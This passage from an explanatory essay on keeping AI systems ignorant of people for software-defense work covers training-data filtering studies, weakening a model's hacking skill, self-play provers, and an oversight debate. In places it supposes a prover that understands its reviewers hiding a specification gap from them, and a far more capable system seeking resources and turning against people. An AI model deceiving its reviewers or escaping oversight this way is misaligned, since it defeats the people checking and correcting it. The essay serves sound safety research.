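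This is less of a problem for proofs than it seems, because understanding people doesn't help a prover get a false proof past a proof checker. But a prover that understood its reviewers could put a gap in the specification where they were least likely to look. The hospital could reduce this risk as Philipp did, by not letting the prover change an approved specification.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

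Developers can try to keep a language model ignorant of a subject by removing that subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Their filter had two stages:

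1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them.
2. A small language model, trained to recognize dangerous biology, judged the remaining documents and removed those that seemed to contain it.

The two filtering stages together used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For the main phase of training, the researchers used only the first stage, a blocklist, and removed every document it caught, about 8% of the total. They used both stages in only one version, for the last 50 billion tokens.

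The filtered models scored no better than chance on a test that didn't let them compare the possible answers, and filtering didn't measurably reduce their unrelated abilities. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering worked somewhat less well than circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a trained model processes harmful text.

Filtering lasted much longer, however. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The training took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could do more of it. The researchers think good training text would be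 harder to obtain than computing power.

The models could still use dangerous knowledge that someone gave them, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defense in the study withstood retraining combined with such passages.

Knowledge of minds would be much harder to filter out than knowledge of dangerous biology. Dangerous biology appears in a small share of documents and has distinctive vocabulary, whereas almost every document has an author who was trying to inform or persuade someone. A filter strict enough to remove all signs of those aims might leave little besides formulas, measurements and uncommented code.

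O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies. When other researchers had filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Understanding people involves both facts, such as that many people reuse passwords, and general habits of thought, such as expecting others to act on what they believe. A model could acquire that habit from novels, court records or commentary on chess games.

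The test with supplied passages also suggests that the developers of a STEM AI would have to filter everything it reads at work, as well as its training data. While securing the hospital's software, the AI would read code, bug reports and requests from its operators, and could learn from them what the developers had kept out of its training.

### A model that could still hack

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to weaken a skill rather than remove a body of facts. Its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is about 400 times the size of the models in the biology study. Moonshot had noticed that the model improved at exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practiced on. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding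 tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

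Most of the skill probably survived because exploiting a flaw is largely ordinary programming. It takes careful reading of code, a good idea of what the machine will do, and persistence when an attempt fails. Moonshot couldn't remove those abilities without ruining the model for its customers.

This was not a strong test of how much filtering can achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering came too late to remove anything K3 already knew. Moonshot's goal was also to avoid extending what freely available models can do, not to make the model ignorant, and it reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. A developer who filtered from the start and accepted a model that was worse at programming might remove much more.

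Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Moonshot tried to remove knowledge of minds. If the ability to predict people consists mostly of facts, the biology result is encouraging. If it grows out of general reasoning, as hacking seems to grow out of programming, removing the obvious material may not achieve much. The second possibility seems more likely, because a system that can plan its own steps toward a goal already has part of what it needs to work out how someone else would plan.

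### Provers that start from axioms

Developers could instead build a system that never reads human text. Garrabrant raised this possibility in his debate with Rohin Shah, noting that programs can learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. He thought something similar might work for mathematics but was less sure about physics.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a small step in this direction. Its agent starts from the axioms of a subject, invents its own problems and trains only on those. The researchers tested it on problems written by people: 35 statements of basic logic from a textbook and 10 levels of a game that teaches proofs about whole numbers. The agent steadily improved on both sets as it trained. But these are beginners' exercises, and the agent proved everything directly from the axioms without building up a library of theorems.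 Verifying an operating system takes hundreds of thousands of lines of proof that depend on one another.

Larger systems often divide the work between a *conjecturer*, which proposes theorems, and a *prover*, which tries to prove them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the conjecturer moves through it at random.

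Conjecturers tend to drift toward theorems that are complicated but unimportant. Chen and Li propose steering them toward a more diverse set of theorems, which doesn't require knowledge of people. But diversity wouldn't lead a system to the hospital's login service, so a person would still have to choose that target. The systems whose results prompted their work are also built on language models, so self-play adds mathematical practice to a model that has already learned from people.

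Shah agreed that narrow systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, can do scientific work better than people without knowing much about human beings. He would bet against training a system to reason well across science in general without that knowledge. Discovering from scratch how to reason might take something like a rerun of evolution, and learning from people is far easier.

### Who notices a missing assumption?

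Under Kumar and Garrabrant's division of labor, the hospital's staff would write the threat model and the specification, which would avoid some of these difficulties. This works well when the staff leave nothing out. Earlier failures show who might notice an omission.

| What was missing | Could a STEM AI notice? |
|---|---|
| The proof about SSH ignored the way real software uses a packet's length before checking the packet. | Yes, by comparing the mathematical model with the code. |
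| The login specification never said to reject people who aren't registered users. | Partly. It could show that a program with a secret phrase passes, but a person has to say that this is wrong. |
| The threat model left out phone calls to the help desk. | Only if someone told it that the help desk can reset passwords. |

For gaps like the one in the second row, the system could help without knowing anything about people. It could write two programs that both meet the specification, find an input that makes them behave differently, and ask which behavior the hospital wants. If one program admits a stranger and the other doesn't, any staff member can answer.

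But most differences between programs don't matter. If the system finds 10,000 of them and the staff can review 50 a day, the review would take 200 working days, and the important one might come last. The system could rank some differences higher for technical reasons, such as an outsider controlling the input or the output depending on data marked secret. To rank them any further, it would have to know what the hospital cares about.

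Gaps like the one in the third row are harder, because they concern parts of the hospital that aren't in the software. A proof might assume that each account belongs to one person, when the nurses on a busy ward all share one. Someone on that ward knows this, but the security engineer may not. The division of labor therefore depends on asking the right people about the assumptions, in words they can understand.

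The staff might have a language model write the specification, since researchers already test how well language models do this. A model that understands people would probably think of the help desk, and might well produce a more complete threat model than a tired engineer. But this would bring back the problem Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, and in the specification, where only people can check for gaps. The hospital would be using the ignorant system only for work that a proof checker can already check.

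### A confined system can build an unconfined one

Hubinger points out that a STEM AI that reasons only about science and engineering might create other models that reason about people. Passing safety guarantees on to the models an AI creates is a general difficulty in AI safety, and he considers it especially serious for STEM AI.

Suppose the hospital asks for a program that detects intruders in its network. Learning programs are good at finding unusual patterns, so the STEM AI designs one, and the hospital trains it on a year of login records. The program learns when each doctor works, who covers for whom, and who tends to open records out of curiosity. It now contains a model of the hospital's staff, although an inspector would have found only statistics in the STEM AI's reasoning.

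Hubinger suggests two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to prevent the system from containing or creating anything that searches for ways to achieve a goal. Or they could allow only *myopic* searches, which choose each output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences. He hopes either limit would be easier to enforce on a system that doesn't model people, since modeling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself. But he thinks it's unclear what the right approach is.

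Adversarial self-play, which Hubinger doesn't discuss in connection with STEM AI, is another way a system might learn about minds. A developer might train a defending program against an attacking one, rewarding each for beating the other. In the example of the guard who protects a pharmacy and a storeroom, suppose the defending program sends the guard to the pharmacy every night after a break-in there. The attacking program gains by learning this habit and going to the storeroom. The defending program then gains by learning what the attacking one expects. Each could end up with a model of another decision-maker's habits and expectations without being trained on any text about people.

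At the minimax solution, the guard goes to the pharmacy on a random 71% of nights and there is nothing left to predict. But the programs reach that solution, if at all, through many rounds in which prediction helps. In richer games, such as attacks on a network with decoys, prediction might keep helping for much longer. To avoid this, developers could calculate the worst case directly, as Brown and colleagues did for power grids, or search with a fuzzer, which has no opponent to learn about.

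They could also restrict what the system produces. A proof, a patch or an air filter design can't learn after people start using it, but the hospital would have to treat any program that keeps learning as a new AI system and inspect it separately.

In the same debate, Garrabrant said reasoning about agents in general also worried him, though less than reasoning about people. He wasn't sure a very powerful system could do without it.

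### Does ignorance make a system easier to oversee?

Garrabrant and Shah agreed that a system that has never learned much about people is less likely to manipulate them, but disagreed about what developers would give up to get such a system.

Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since he wrote about them with Kumar, and he now emphasized what overseers can see inside a system. He thought that with twenty years of work, overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. He thought it would be safer to forbid both kinds of thinking about people, because overseers would then only have to make the easier distinction.

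Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He at first argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task and hardly on how people train it. Garrabrant replied that many safety methods have people judge the system's reasoning as well as its answers, and that these judgments carry a lot of information about the judges. Shah accepted this for scientific tasks. He guessed, using figures he admitted were invented, that judging the reasoning might multiply what a physics system learns about people by ten, but add only 1% to what a marketing system learns.

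Developers therefore must choose between two risks. If people supervise how a system reasons, it learns about its supervisors. If they judge only its answers, it may develop ways of reasoning that nobody understands, and a dangerous one could go unnoticed. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk is greater, and wanted researchers to work on both.

Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. He mostly accepted that a STEM AI only somewhat more capable than people would be safer than the alternative, but he worried much more about a far more capable one. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the world outside its subject, including people. It might then learn about them quickly and turn against them, without the years of supervised training that might have taught it to help. Garrabrant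 replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on such systems forever.

Defense supports Garrabrant's side better than most work does, because software can check many of the answers. A proof checker can reject a bad proof and a bug oracle can confirm a memory error, so developers could train a system on these tasks without people judging its reasoning. The developers would still know little about how it reasons, and correct proofs wouldn't show what else it might do given the chance. Other parts of defense have no automatic test. For example, designers have to ask nurses whether they will wear a new respirator for months, and a system that learned from their answers would be learning about people.
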